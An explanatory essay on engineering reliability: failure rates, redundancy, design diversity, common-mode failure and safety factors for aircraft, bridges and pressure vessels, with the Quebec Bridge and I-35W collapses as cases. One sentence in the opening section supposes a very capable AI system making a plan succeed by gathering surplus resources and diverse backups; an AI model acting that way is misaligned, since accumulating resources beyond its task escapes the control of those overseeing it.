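# Safety Factors, Redundancy and Design Diversity in Engineering Reliability

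## How engineers define and measure reliability

Reliability engineering studies how often structures, machines and software fail and what designers can do about it. Engineers use a few main methods. They make parts stronger than the expected load requires, fit spares, build some of those spares to a different design in case the first contains a mistake, and add further protection in case all of these fail. Each method adds expense, weight or effort, but makes the system more likely to do its job.

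Engineers can estimate how much certainty these methods provide, and when spending more stops helping, partly from arithmetic and partly from the record of aircraft, reactors, bridges and programs built this way. This also matters for artificial intelligence, because a very capable AI system that had to make a plan succeed could deliberately over-engineer it with surplus resources, backups, and backups that work by different means. Whether it could achieve the same certainty as the builders of an airliner depends on exactly what those builders get for their money, which requires some definitions to explain.

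### A probability, an interval and a set of conditions

Reliability has a narrower meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment, and the *reliability* entry (2015) in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines the term as the probability that an item performs as required over a given interval, under given conditions. A figure such as "99% reliable" therefore means little unless the requirement, interval and conditions are stated. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds, so a valve that takes 16 has failed even though it closed. The interval is often a number of hours, but Electropedia's *reliability of an item* also allows operating cycles or distance run. The conditions include load,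 environment and maintenance. For example, a pump that lasts for years in clean water may not last long in sandy water.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually quote a failure rate, the number of failures to expect per hour of operation, and write it as λ. If the rate stays constant, the probability of surviving *t* hours is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A component with a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours has a 99.9% chance of getting through a ten-hour job. Its chance of reaching 10,000 hours is only 37%, which surprises people who mistake the rate for a lifespan. These figures assume a constant failure rate, which is a simplification. New parts fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because of wear. Lundteigen and Rausand note that analysts often assume a constant rate where it does not fully hold.

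Some equipment rarely has to act. A reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when temperatures or pressures go outside their limits, may have nothing to do for months. The relevant measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not respond correctly when it is needed.

The two measures are related because idle equipment can fail without anyone noticing. If a standby valve fails at a constant rate λ of two per million hours and technicians test it once a year, a failure occurs on average halfway between tests and leaves the valve out of action for about half a year. The average probability of failure on demand is then roughly λT/2, where T is the time between tests. Here that is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or a little under 1%. Monthly tests would reduce it to below one in a thousand without any change to the valve's design.

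### One in a billion hours, one in ten thousand demands

Each catastrophic failure condition in a large passenger aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A catastrophic failure condition is a particular way the aircraft's systems could fail that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

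The figure of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was certifying Concorde. The authority took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed there were at most a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

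The FAA keeps the figure because the safety of aircraft in service has remained acceptable, but qualifies it heavily. The figure is not an accident-rate goal, and an analysis may miss it by a factor of three and still comply. No single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If a hundred conditions were all at the limit, the fleet could expect about nine catastrophes, an unacceptable number. The limit is therefore adequate only if most conditions are far less likely than it allows. Whether engineers can demonstrate such a low rate before the aircraft enters service is a separate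 problem.

Sizewell B, a pressurized water reactor on the English coast, has a computer-based primary protection system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the system's reliability requirement as no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study showed that the reactor's overall risk would still be tolerable. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, still treats one in 10,000 as the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. It advises developers without a robust justification to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands.

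A failure target of one in a billion looks 100,000 times stricter than one in 10,000, but the first is per hour and the second is per demand. If a protection system faces one demand a year, a failure on one demand in 10,000 leaves the plant without that system's help once in 10,000 years, or about once in 88 million hours. The first target is then only about eleven times stricter. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, relates the two measures in much the same way. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, tabulates the standard's strictest level as a failure on between one demand in 10,000 and one in 100,000, or a dangerous failure rate between one in 100 million and one in a billion per hour. The ratio between the two scales is 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

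### A worn bearing and a wrong formula

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a condition inside a system, from a failure, which is an event at a particular time when the system stops performing as required. Suppose a pump has to deliver between 100 and 110 liters a minute. One of its bearings wears for months while the pump still delivers 105, and then the output drops to 95. The worn bearing is the fault, and the drop in output is the failure.

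Software follows the same pattern, except that it doesn't wear out. If a programmer puts a wrong formula into the pump's controller, the fault exists from that day, but years may pass before some combination of inputs causes the program to use the formula. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe this sequence as a chain in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A dormant fault becomes active and produces an error, meaning a wrong value in the system's internal state. If the error reaches the output, the system fails. Many errors never reach it, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never needs it.

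Definitions of "fault" vary. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines it as an inability to perform as required, so the pump has no fault until its output falls short. The wider sense, which covers any internal flaw that could lead to a failure, suits design mistakes better because every copy of a product can contain the same mistake before any copy has failed.

The bearing and the formula also need different fixes. Wear causes what IEC 61508 calls a random hardware failure, which results from physical degradation at a time nobody can predict exactly. Replacing the bearing fixes it. The formula causes a systematic failure. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), such a failure consistently occurs under particular conditions, so an engineer can reproduce it by applying those conditions again. Replacing the program with a new copy doesn't help, because the copy contains the same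 formula. Somebody has to change the design or the procedure that let the mistake in. Hardware can also fail systematically. Lundteigen and Rausand list a valve installed in the wrong direction and a gas detector left covered after commissioning.

A wrong formula in a program fails every time under the same conditions, but Littlewood and colleagues give its failure a probability because those conditions arise unpredictably. A protection program faces a very large number of possible demands, each with some chance of being the next to occur. It handles most of them correctly, and its probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the few it mishandles.

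Suppose a program contains a wrong formula that makes it fail only on demands in which pressure falls while temperature climbs quickly. If these make up one demand in 5,000, the program fails at that rate, and the failures look random to the operators. Correcting the formula without introducing a new mistake eliminates these failures. If the owner moves the unrepaired program to another plant where such demands are ten times as common, it fails ten times as often.

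Lundteigen and Rausand write that failure rates in service are often higher than the manufacturer suggested, partly because manufacturers' figures mainly cover random hardware failures, while users also encounter systematic ones. Littlewood and colleagues add that design flaws now account for a larger proportion even of hardware failures, because engineers have become better at limiting the effects of physical failures.

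### Two coins and two pumps

Two coin tosses are independent because the result of the first does not change the chance of heads on the second, which stays at one half. The chance of two heads is therefore ½ × ½, or one quarter. By the same rule, two pumps that each fail on one demand in 100 will both fail on one demand in 10,000, if one pump's failure does not change the chance that the other fails.

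If both pumps are in one basement and a flood accompanies one demand in 1,000, flooding disables both pumps ten times as often as coincidental failures do, and the chance of losing both rises to about 1.1 in 1,000. Replacing them with pumps ten times as reliable would hardly help. The pair would still fail about once in 1,000 demands, because the flood would disable the new pumps too.

The FAA's definitions count as a single failure any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. A safety case that relied on the two pumps would have to treat the loss of both to a flood as a single failure, and the rule against catastrophic single failures would apply. Identical copies of a program are even less independent than the pumps, because the same inputs lead them all to the same wrong formula. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme,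 1992) found that common-mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability that the designers could claim.

### Series and parallel

Parts are in series when the system needs every one of them, like the links of a chain. If they fail independently, their chances of success multiply:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a system needs all of its hundred parts to work, and each has a 99.9% chance of working, the system has a 90.5% chance. With a thousand such parts, the chance falls to 37%. When the individual chances of failure are very small, adding them gives approximately the system's chance of failure. A hundred catastrophic conditions, each with a one in a billion chance, therefore add up to Concorde's one in ten million. The aircraft is a series system in this respect, since any one of the conditions is enough to destroy it.

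Parts are in parallel when any one of them can do the job alone. The system then fails only if all of them fail, so it is the chances of failure, Q, that multiply:

Q = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ

Three independent pumps that each fail on one demand in 100 will all fail together on one demand in a million. Redundancy is attractive because it lets engineers combine mediocre parts into a system far more reliable than any single part they could build.

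For parts in series, the sum of the individual failure chances is an upper limit even when the failures are not independent, so an analyst who adds them errs on the safe side. For parts in parallel, a shared cause of failure makes the true figure higher than the product, and the error doesn't show in the calculation. With three pumps in the floodable basement, the product is still one in a million, but the true figure is about one in a thousand.

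Real systems mix the two arrangements. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes each as four channels with two-out-of-four voting. Any two channels can shut the reactor down, so each system still works if two channels fail, and a false alarm in one channel cannot stop the plant.

### Which failures each method is for

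The FAA warns that designers usually need to combine two or more techniques. Four are common across industries. Margin, which is strength or capacity beyond what the expected conditions require, is meant to allow for heavier loads or weaker materials than the designer assumed. Redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs, is meant to tolerate random failures, because these occur in similar parts at different times. Design diversity, which means using differently designed components for one function, is meant to tolerate systematic failures. It is the reason for pairing Sizewell B's computer-based protection system with a non-computerized secondary one, an arrangement that a minister described to Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Defense in depth, a succession of protective layers, is meant to tolerate the complete failure of an earlier layer, including failures that nobody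 foresaw.

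## Safety factors: what a margin covers and what it does not

If a hook maker expects a hook to lift one ton and forges it to hold two, the extra ton is margin and the safety factor is two. Industries define load and strength differently, so two parts with the same safety factor may not be equally safe.

Aerospace engineers start from the limit load, the largest load they expect in service. They multiply it by the safety factor to get the ultimate load, which the structure must withstand without breaking. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a review for NASA, trace these definitions to the US Army Air Corps, which introduced them in the 1930s because engineers were using the terms inconsistently. The margin of safety is whatever strength remains beyond the ultimate load:

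margin of safety = (load the part can carry ÷ ultimate load) − 1

Suppose a wing bracket has a limit load of 100 kilonewtons and a safety factor of 1.5, so its ultimate load is 150 kilonewtons. If the bracket can carry 165 kilonewtons, its margin of safety is 0.10. A bracket with a margin of safety of zero would still pass, because it would have the full factor of 1.5. Many mechanical engineering textbooks leave out the ultimate load and divide the strength by the expected load, which gives the same bracket a safety factor of 1.65 and a margin of safety of 0.65.

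### When load and strength both vary

Two brackets made from the same drawing break at slightly different loads, and the loads they carry vary with weather, cargo and handling. The load-and-strength model therefore represents strength and load as bell curves. Average strength is higher than average load, but the tails of the curves overlap, so an unusually weak part can fail under an unusually heavy load.

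Call the strength R and the load S, with averages μ_R and μ_S and standard deviations σ_R and σ_S. The part survives as long as R − S is above zero. If R and S are independent and normally distributed, their difference is normally distributed too. Its average is μ_R − μ_S, and its standard deviation is √(σ_R² + σ_S²), because the variances of independent quantities add. The reliability index, β, is the number of these standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

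β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Engineers often express the spreads as fractions of the averages, V_R = σ_R/μ_R and V_S = σ_S/μ_S. If n is average strength over average load, dividing the top and bottom by μ_S gives

β = (n − 1) / √(n²V_R² + V_S²)

The chance of failure is the area under the normal curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the average.

With a spread of 10% in strength and 20% in load, n = 1.5 gives β = 0.5/0.25 = 2.0, and about 2 parts in 100 fail. Raising n to 2 gives a β of 3.5 and about 2 failures in 10,000. Doubling the strength to n = 3 gives a β of 5.5 and a chance of failure of about 1 in 70 million, more than a million times lower than at n = 1.5.

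The spreads matter as much as the factor. If the load varies by 30% instead of 20%, the same part with n = 2 has a β of only 2.8 and fails nearly 3 times in 1,000, about fourteen times as often. For this reason, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the factor as a statistical distribution, gives any single value engineering significance only as a kind of average, and proposes the probability of failure as the proper measure of safety.

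That probability also depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Suppose the averages and spreads stay the same, but both quantities follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer upper tail. At n = 1.5, the chance of failure rises only from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100. At n = 3, it rises from 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 4 million. Few engineers have enough data to tell which curve is right so far from the average, so a very small calculated probability depends partly on the curve they chose.

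Airliners can have a safety factor of 1.5 without an intolerable 2 in 100 chance of failure because the official factor compares a deliberately high load with a deliberately low strength. In the example, if the limit load is two standard deviations above the average load and the design strength is two standard deviations below the average strength, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to an n of about 2.6. The chance of failure is then about 1 in 2.4 million.

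### What the aerospace factor is for

NASA engineers disagree about what the aerospace factor covers. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, write that it covers accidental loads above the limit, deflections at those loads that could endanger the structure, and parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within the drawing tolerance. Analysts use simplified thicknesses to save work, because a large spacecraft has tens of thousands of structural parts.

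Zipay and colleagues say the factor does not cover wrong analysis, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes and missing parts. If the factor happens to keep a badly made part from failing, they call that "merely a serendipitous occurrence". Engineers handle material variation separately, by designing to statistically conservative strength values before they apply the factor.

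Raju and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They want the factor to cover the limits of the analysis and ordinary variation in materials and workmanship, but not uncertainty about external loads. Both groups agree that it should not cover a poor understanding of how the part might fail.

The disagreement matters because margin used up by one problem is not available for another. Suppose an analyst overlooks something and a wing part is 20% weaker than calculated. If the part was designed for 1.5 times the limit load, it breaks at 1.2 times. It survives normal service, but it breaks in a gust that loads the wing to 1.3 times the limit, which the design should have withstood.

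Accident records support at least Zipay and colleagues' point that aircraft do meet loads above the limit. In 1979 a Boeing 727 rolled into a spiral dive over Michigan, lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and flew faster than its structural speed limit. The crew landed the badly damaged plane in Detroit, and nobody died. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes over the Pacific, with forces of up to five times gravity, before its crew regained control.

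In other cases, the aircraft was destroyed. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in a gust far above its design limit. In 1981 a tornado near Rotterdam destroyed a Fokker F28, killing all 17 people on board. In 1991 a thrust reverser, which is meant to slow an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Lauda Air 767, and the aircraft disintegrated over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. Zipay and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to calculate a survival rate, but they suggest that the safety factor is useful against moderate excesses and not against arbitrarily large ones.

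Some spacecraft engineers have also treated a large factor as a substitute for testing. Early in the Space Shuttle program, some Air Force payloads had already passed tests to ultimate load but needed modifications to fly on the Shuttle. Engineers agreed to certify the modifications by calculation alone, as long as the calculations used a factor of 2.0. The practice spread among payload designers, and many came to treat it as a general rule for structures that had never been tested. Zipay and colleagues reject the rule because a factor of 2.0 gives no assurance if the analyst has misunderstood which parts carry the load.

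### Most structural failures start with a mistake

The load-and-strength model assumes that the designer has the averages and spreads right. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, reported that most structural failures come from errors in planning, design, construction and use, not from random variation in materials and loads. He wrote that the newer probability-based design codes treated random variation better than the older codes but still did not account for errors.

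Later reviews report similar findings. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) lists five studies, from 1987 to 2011, that all attribute most failures to human error. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error.

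These percentages need careful interpretation. An opinion column in STRUCTURE magazine attributes all structural failures to human factors, arguing that materials only follow physical laws and cannot make mistakes. Under that definition, the share is always 100%. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators often stop at "human error" without asking about the deadlines, budgets and working conditions behind it. The share is also high partly because safety factors make random failures rare, so mistakes account for most of the failures that remain. Still, Ellingwood's comparison is the relevant one here, and it means that the model's calculated probability leaves out the most common causes of collapse.

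Small mistakes are common. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which Stewart surveyed 25 small design tasks and found an average error rate of 1.6%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a design with 50 such steps has a 56% chance of containing at least one error before anyone checks it. Most buildings stay up, so most of these errors must either be too small to matter or get caught.

### The Quebec Bridge

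On August 29, 1907, a cantilever bridge under construction across the St. Lawrence River near Quebec collapsed in about 20 seconds, killing 75 of the 86 men working on it. Peter Szlapka of the Phoenix Bridge Company had designed the bridge, and Theodore Cooper, one of the best-known bridge engineers in North America, had approved the design.

The bridge was much heavier than its designers had planned. Griggs (2015), in *The Quebec Bridge, Part 1*, explains that they lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but Szlapka kept using his weight estimate for the shorter span. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) gives the figures. In April 1904 Szlapka expected the bridge to weigh no more than about 62.7 million pounds. The weight calculated from the finished drawings was 73.3 million pounds, and the actual steel weighed about 1% more than that, which put it about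 18% above his estimate. Near the central posts, stresses in the main chords (the large members along the edges of the frame) were 10% higher than the design assumed. The stresses rose by a smaller percentage than the weight because the chords also carried train and wind loads, which had not changed.

Cooper learned of the error in early 1906, when much of the steel had been made and some was in place. He estimated the extra stress at 7% to 10% and let the work go on because he believed the bridge was still within the limits of safety.

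Those limits were already unusually narrow. In 1903 Cooper had raised the allowable stress (the force per square inch that designers may put on the steel), which in effect lowered the safety factor. The commission found that the new stresses were higher than any established by past practice.

The main cause of the collapse was the design of the lower chords, which were in compression, though the commission found that the weight error "tended to hasten" the collapse. Each chord consisted of four upright steel ribs joined by a light lattice. Nobody had good evidence of how strong such a member was. The largest column in the test records that the commission collected had a cross section of less than 33 square inches, while the failed chords had about 780. The Phoenix companies had a testing machine powerful enough to break a large scale model and used it for 78 tests on eyebars, which work in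 tension, but they tested no model of a compression chord until after the collapse.

Szlapka and Cooper had therefore overestimated the strength and underestimated the load, so the margin was much smaller than either man believed. The same mistake affected every chord of that design. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, chord A9L buckled first, followed immediately by A9R, its counterpart on the other side of the bridge.

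### How much error a margin can absorb

The load-and-strength model can also include mistakes. Suppose one design in 1,000 contains an error that halves the strength. A structure with this error that was meant to have n = 3 has n = 1.5, and fails about 2 times in 100. Across all designs, the error contributes 0.001 × 0.02, or about 2 failures in 100,000. That is more than 1,000 times the original figure of 1 in 70 million, so almost all of the risk comes from the designs with the error.

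The table compares this with a worse error that leaves a quarter of the strength. The spreads are still 10% for strength and 20% for load.

| Intended n | No errors | 1 design in 1,000 has half its strength | 1 design in 1,000 has a quarter of its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| 2 | 2 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 70 million | 2 in 100,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
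| 4 | 1 in 100 billion | 2 in 10 million | 5 in 10,000 |

In the third column, where some designs have half the strength they should, raising n from 3 to 4 makes failure about 100 times less likely. With the larger error, the same increase reduces the risk by less than half. A margin can therefore happen to cover a mistake, but only if the mistake is small enough. Ren and colleagues accept that a high margin covers errors to some extent, but add that it controls neither how often errors occur nor how large they are. They quote the engineer D. E. Allen's judgment that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

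The case for margins is stronger when the problem is ignorance. The Royal Commission concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of Quebec's span with existing knowledge if they used considerably more metal than better knowledge would require. Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue more generally in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that probabilities help set priorities, but that engineers still need safety factors for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. But the extra metal has to go in the right place. Thicker ribs in Quebec's chords would have helped little if the lattice between them had still been too weak.

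The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis stood for 40 years with a design error. Its gusset plates, the steel sheets that connect its beams, were about half an inch thick instead of an inch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin*. After the bridge opened in 1967, the state added lanes and thickened the roadway concrete from 6.5 inches to 8.5. Nobody checked whether the plates could bear the extra weight, because nobody knew that they were too thin, MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008) reported. The bridge collapsed in August 2007 and killed 13 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the original design error, combined with the added weight and the traffic and construction loads that day. The safety margin had absorbed the error for decades but also kept it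 hidden, so later engineers added weight without knowing that the bridge was weaker than they assumed.

Checking the design reduces the number of errors directly. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the strength-halving errors, the n = 3 structure's chance of failure would fall from about 2 in 100,000 to 2 in a million, with no extra steel. De Haan and colleagues simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building, giving each step a chance of error and a range of error sizes. Without checks, 78% of the designs were free of error. The share rose to 85% when the designer checked the work and to 89% when a superior checked it too. For an experienced designer, the superior's check also made the simulated beam about a fifth as likely to fail. De Haan and colleagues warn that the model's error rates are subjective, so the results are useful only for comparing ways of working.

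## Why aircraft, bridges and pressure vessels use different safety factors

Aircraft designers use a safety factor of 1.5, while designers of ordinary pressure vessels, such as gas tanks, use 3.5. Bridge designers have no single factor. The 1.5 and 3.5 are ratios of different quantities, so a pressure vessel is not necessarily more than twice as safe as an aircraft.

Part of the confusion arises because steel has two strengths. A steel bar under a moderate pull stretches slightly and springs back. Above its yield strength it stays stretched, but it can take more load until it reaches its tensile strength and breaks. An aircraft structure must withstand the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load without breaking.

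Pressure vessel designers in the United States follow the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) explains that under Division 1, the code's rules for ordinary vessels, the designer divides the metal's tensile strength by 3.5 and its yield strength by 1.5, and the lower result is the highest stress allowed. Other limits apply at high temperatures, where metal under load slowly stretches.

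US bridge designers put a separate factor on each kind of load. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, give the formula in the national bridge code, which in simplified symbols is

1.25D + 1.50W + 1.75L < φR

D is the weight of the structure, W the weight of the road surface, and L the traffic load, including the jolting of moving trucks. R is the strength, which bridge engineers call resistance. The factor φ is 1 for steel girders and 0.9 for reinforced concrete beams. Traffic has the largest factor because it is the hardest to predict.

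### One steel bar under three rules

Aircraft builders in the 1920s used 1025 steel. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) lists its tensile strength as 55,000 pounds per square inch and its yield strength as 36,000, so a bar with a cross section of one square inch would yield under a pull of 36,000 pounds and break at 55,000.

An aircraft designer could give this bar a limit load of 36,000 pounds. Dividing its breaking load of 55,000 pounds by the factor of 1.5 would allow slightly more, 36,700 pounds, but the bar would then stretch permanently. A vessel designer using Division 1 could load it to only 15,700 pounds, which is 55,000 divided by 3.5. For the bridge, suppose half the load is the structure's own weight and half is traffic, so the average factor is 1.5. If the designer counts the bar as failed when it yields, it can carry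 24,000 pounds, which is 36,000 divided by 1.5.

| Rule | Permitted load (pounds) | Yield strength ÷ load | Tensile strength ÷ load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 36,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Bridge | 24,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Vessel, Division 1 | 15,700 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Vessel, alternative rules with a factor of 2.4 | 22,900 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The average bridge factor of 1.5 equals the aircraft factor, but the same bar can carry a third less load in a bridge because the bridge factor is measured from yield strength rather than tensile strength. Measured from tensile strength, the bridge factor is 2.3, almost the same as the 2.4 in ASME's alternative rules for pressure vessels, so nearly all of the apparent difference between 1.5 and 2.4 comes from how the factors are defined. The difference between aircraft and Division 1 vessels is real, since the same bar can carry 2.3 times as much load in an aircraft.

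The ratio between the stresses these rules allow varies with the steel. For a stronger steel with a tensile strength of 95,000 pounds per square inch and a yield strength of 75,000, the bridge rule would allow a stress of 50,000 and the alternative vessel rules only 39,600.

The definitions of load differ less. An aircraft's limit load is roughly the largest that engineers expect, and a bridge's design traffic load is roughly the largest they expect over 75 years. A vessel's pressure can briefly exceed its design value. *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) gives the limit during a fire as 21% above the maximum allowable working pressure. At that limit, the safety factor of 3.5 falls to about 2.9, even before the heat weakens the steel.

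### How aircraft designers arrived at 1.5

Until about 1930, aircraft rules combined the expected load and the safety factor in one number. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) describes American flight tests of the early 1920s in which a fighter pulling out of dives reached about 8 g. Fighters then had to withstand up to 12 g, which implied a safety factor of about 1.5.

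The US Air Corps made the 1.5 factor explicit in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and adopted it as a general design requirement in March 1934. According to Modlin and Zipay, nobody could justify 1.5 statistically at the time, and the evidence for it was that aircraft whose designs implied that factor were flying safely. They reject the popular story that 1.5 came from the ratio of tensile to yield strength in an aluminum alloy, because the tail requirement predated the Air Corps's use of that alloy and the ratio in other aircraft materials ranged from about 1.2 to 1.85.

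Other countries chose larger factors without necessarily building stronger aircraft. Germany settled on 1.8, but for very heavy aircraft its rules assumed a limit load of twice the aircraft's weight, while the American rules assumed 2.5 times. The German structure therefore had to withstand 3.6 times the aircraft's weight (1.8 × 2), and the American one 3.75 times (1.5 × 2.5). Ebner concluded that both the expected loads and the ultimate loads in these rules were "empirical quantities which have hardly any physical significance".

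The spacecraft factor of 1.4 began with the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned US military spaceplane. Air Force engineers wanted a lighter booster but were unsure how its large pressurized tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, so they combined the 1.4 with a factor of 1.1 on yield. Contrary to the engineers' intent, NASA programs later accepted the 1.4 without the yield factor. In the early 1990s a working group from all the NASA centers agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures if engineers tested a separate prototype.

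### How the vessel factor fell from 5

ASME traces its code, first published in 1915, to a public need for protection from boiler explosions, especially one that destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Before the Second World War, designers divided tensile strength by 5.

The code committees reduced the safety factor from 5 to 4 to save steel during World War II, according to a history by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder that Oland and colleagues reprint. The next reduction had technical and commercial reasons. Most other countries did not use a factor of about 4 on tensile strength, so their manufacturers could design to higher stresses and sell vessels that needed less steel. In 1996 the committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a closely associated research group, whether a smaller factor would be safe. The council reviewed improvements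 in vessel construction since the early 1940s and reported favorably.

The factor of 3.5 appeared in the code's 1999 Addenda. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) gives the technical reasons as better steelmaking, welding and inspection, and better knowledge of how steel fractures. The change raised the permitted stress by up to 14%, but made no difference for steels already limited by the yield rule.

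ASME had offered designers another way to save steel since 1968, when it published alternative rules called Division 2. Under the ordinary rules, a designer calculates only the basic stress around the circumference of the vessel wall. The safety factor and standard shapes allow for the higher stresses at corners and openings. ASME (1969) explained that a detailed analysis could replace part of "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". Division 2 therefore required more analysis and allowed a factor of 3 on tensile strength.

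The 2007 edition of Division 2 reduced the factor to 2.4. Lower and colleagues describe the 2.4 as a margin against bursting that must also cover uncertainty about materials, loads, welding, shape and the design method. The 2021 edition still allows it, but only for a class of vessels whose specifications a qualified engineer has certified. For the 1025 steel bar, reducing the factor below about 2.3 would not raise the allowable stress any further, because the yield rule would then set the limit.

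The 2007 edition also changed the formula for combining stresses that act in different directions. The older formula could overestimate the combined stress by about 15%, which gave designers a margin not counted in the official safety factor. Designers who use the newer, more accurate formula for a detailed analysis lose that margin.

### How bridge engineers worked back from a target

The US bridge code team chose a target reliability first, then looked for safety factors that would achieve it. *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges* (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000) describes the method. The team selected about 200 representative bridges and calculated the reliability index, β, for designs under the old rules. After considering how well existing bridges had performed, they set a target of β = 3.5, which corresponds to a calculated chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 for a main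 girder over its design life. The chance for a whole bridge is usually much lower, because other girders can take over some of the load.

The calculation needed data on the heaviest trucks a bridge would carry. Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, explain that no reliable US data existed in the 1980s, so the team used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. The team treated the survey as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated it to 75 years, a period nearly 2,000 times as long, leaving out two extremely heavy trucks as outliers. They had almost no data on how often similar heavy trucks cross side by side, so they assumed, based on judgment, that about one truck in 450 would have an identical one next to it.

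Late in the work, the team increased the assumed traffic from 1,000 to 5,000 trucks a day. This raised the largest expected bending load by only about 2.5%, because record loads grow slowly as more trucks cross. The factor on traffic rose from 1.7 to 1.75. The team also had to assume that maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength and that trucks would not get heavier.

The result has held up well despite the thin data. Nowak and Iatsko repeated the calculation with records of 34 million vehicles from 37 locations in 18 states and still found a β of about 3.5. They kept the original strength figures, although newer tests suggested that girders were on average 5% to 10% stronger.

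They also proposed lowering the factors to 1.20 for all weight and 1.60 for traffic, and lowering φ for steel from 1 to 0.9. Dividing the new factors by 0.9 gives 1.33 for weight and 1.78 for traffic, slightly more than the present 1.25 and 1.75, though 1.33 is less than the present 1.50 for the road surface. A steel girder would therefore need about as much steel as before.

### Why real differences remain

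Extra strength usually adds weight, which is a much greater penalty in an aircraft than on the ground. From a study of aluminum aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Modlin and Zipay calculate that structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of the structure's weight. Raising it from 1.5 to 3.5 would add about 67% if the relation still held, but 3.5 is well beyond the range they consider. A stationary tank with thicker walls costs more to make, but its extra weight does not have to be carried in flight.

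The simplicity of the Division 1 calculation is a better explanation for the ranking than control over the load. A pressure vessel with a relief valve has the best-controlled load of the three, yet it has the largest factor. Near an opening, the true stress is higher than the calculated stress, so part of the factor of 3.5 goes to covering the difference. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, rely on a competent analysis of the structure.

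Testing a prototype also reduces the need for margin. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends a factor of 2.6 for untested spacecraft structures, instead of 1.4. The untested launch shroud of Skylab, the first US space station, had a factor of 3.0. Vessel makers test their products, but only moderately above the maximum allowable working pressure. Oland and colleagues put the minimum for a gas-pressure test under the 2015 Division 2 rules at about 1.15 times that pressure. Such a test can reveal a leak or a very weak weld, but it doesn't show that the vessel would survive 2.4 times the allowable pressure.

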